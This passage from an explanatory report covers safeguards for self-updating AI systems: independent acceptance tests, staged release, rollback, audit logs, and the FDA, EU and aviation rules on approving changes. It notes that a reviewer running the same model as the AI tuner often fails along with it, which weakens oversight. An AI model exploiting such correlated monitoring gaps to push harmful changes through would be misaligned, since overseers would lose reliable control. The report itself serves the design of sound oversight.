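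The acceptance tests should use fresh tasks, include enough runs to detect the expected difference, and be independent of the tuner. Suppose a tuner proposes a harmful change in one case out of ten, and a reviewing program misses one harmful change in ten. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the tuner's, only 1% of proposals are harmful changes that get through. If the reviewer misses every harmful change the tuner proposes because they make the same mistakes, 10% are. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model often failed together, so a second copy of the tuner's model makes a weak reviewer.

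After these tests, the owner can release the change to a small share of the work. Suppose an agent that makes errors on 5% of 1,000 weekly refund requests gets a new version, which first receives 50 of them. If the new version makes errors on 10%, this limited release causes an average of 2.5 extra errors in the first week instead of 50. An automatic rule could restore the old version if at least seven of the 50 requests went wrong:

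| True error rate of the new version | Chance of automatic rollback |
|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | 1% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 30% | More than 99% |

The rule catches a disaster quickly but usually misses a doubling of the error rate. Detecting a doubling reliably takes about 430 requests per version, or almost nine weeks at 50 requests a week. If the owner raises this to 250 a week after a good start, detection takes less than two more weeks. A limited release only works if the agent handles a representative sample of requests, because its error rate on simple requests is a poor guide to its error rate on the rest.

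Restoring the old version does not recover money already paid, and it may not remove what the agent has learned. If the new version saved a harmful procedure in memory, the old version could read and follow it. The owner should save the memory, tools and permissions with each version and restore them together. An automatic rollback also needs a version that still works. AURORA, for example, returns to its last verified controller after two failed redesigns. But if the company's refund policy has changed since the old agent was saved, that agent may consistently apply the wrong rules.

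The records must be detailed enough to reconstruct what happened. For a self-tuning system, Tan asks for a log of each change in conditions, the old and new settings, and the outcome. For rewritten code, the record should include the exact edits, the reason for the change, the test results and the fallback. Pan and colleagues would also measure how many serious actions the controls miss, how often they raise false alarms, how quickly they contain a failure, and what share of unsafe actions they stop before any outside effect.

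Failures in service show whether the repairs worked. In the California self-driving data, Pan and colleagues found that disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% a month at Pony AI, more than chance would explain. Waymo's trend was inconclusive, so they recommend continuing to monitor it rather than claiming progress. Their analysis groups the results by company and month, so it cannot show which software update helped. To compare individual self-updates, an owner has to record the software version with every failure and every hour of use.

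### What regulators allow

Regulators traditionally approve a fixed design. In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

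The FDA's guidance for AI software, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

- A description of the planned changes, which states whether updates will be automatic or manual and whether all devices will receive the same ones.
- A protocol for making each change. It covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

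The device must keep its intended use. For example, a plan for software that detects fractures in X-rays might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the software still finds a stated share of fractures in a protected test set. The plan could not allow the software to start diagnosing tumours. The FDA cannot inspect every possible retrained model in advance, so it relies on the maker's procedure for producing and rejecting updates.

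The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach to high-risk AI. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the law. If a system continues to learn in service, changes that its provider specified at the first assessment and documented don't count as substantial modifications. Article 15 also requires providers to address feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect its later inputs. For example, a hiring program might wrongly reject applicants from one college. If it is retrained only on the performance of people the company hired, the new training data won't show that those rejections were mistakes.

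These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under certain other EU safety laws. Authorities have not yet shown how strictly they will interpret a change "foreseen" at assessment, which matters because a vague plan could cover almost anything.

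The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that developers freeze before approval. A frozen model can still be wrong, but the authority can examine the same version that will fly. For the same reason, a controller that reads its settings from a fixed table is easier to approve than one that learns.

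### Approving each change or a range of changes

Reviewing every change lets an independent expert examine the new version itself, including any effects that nobody predicted when the machine entered service. But a machine with a known fault may stay in use while its owner waits for the review. If each review took three months, the warehouse robot could change its speed four times a year instead of every week, and its pads might wear out before it was allowed to slow down.

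Approving a range removes that delay. This works best when engineers can test the whole range, as they can with twelve speeds. Four settings with twelve values each give 20,736 combinations, and a retrained model has too many possible versions to count. When engineers can't test the whole range, the regulator has to trust the acceptance tests, including their ability to detect faults that nobody expected. Each new version must also be compared with the one the regulator originally approved, because small losses can add up.

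Whether the extra review is worthwhile depends on how long a harmful change would otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose a machine fails 20 times a month. Nine out of ten proposed changes reduce this to 10, and the tenth raises it to 60. If a review takes six months and catches every harmful change, the delay causes an average of 0.9 × 10 × 6 = 54 extra failures per proposal. Without the review, harmful changes that go unnoticed for T months cause an average of 0.1 × 40 × T = 4T extra failures per proposal. The review prevents more failures than it causes only if T is longer than 13.5 months.

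With good monitoring and quick rollback, the owner should find most harmful changes well before then, which favours approving a range. But the calculation treats all failures as equally serious and assumes that rollback works. If a single failure could bring down an aircraft, finding the fault within a week would be too late, and a six-month review could be worth the delay even if it prevented only one such change in a thousand. The regulator can also combine the two approaches, letting the owner adjust the robot's speed within an approved range but requiring a separate review before a newly trained controller can choose the grip.
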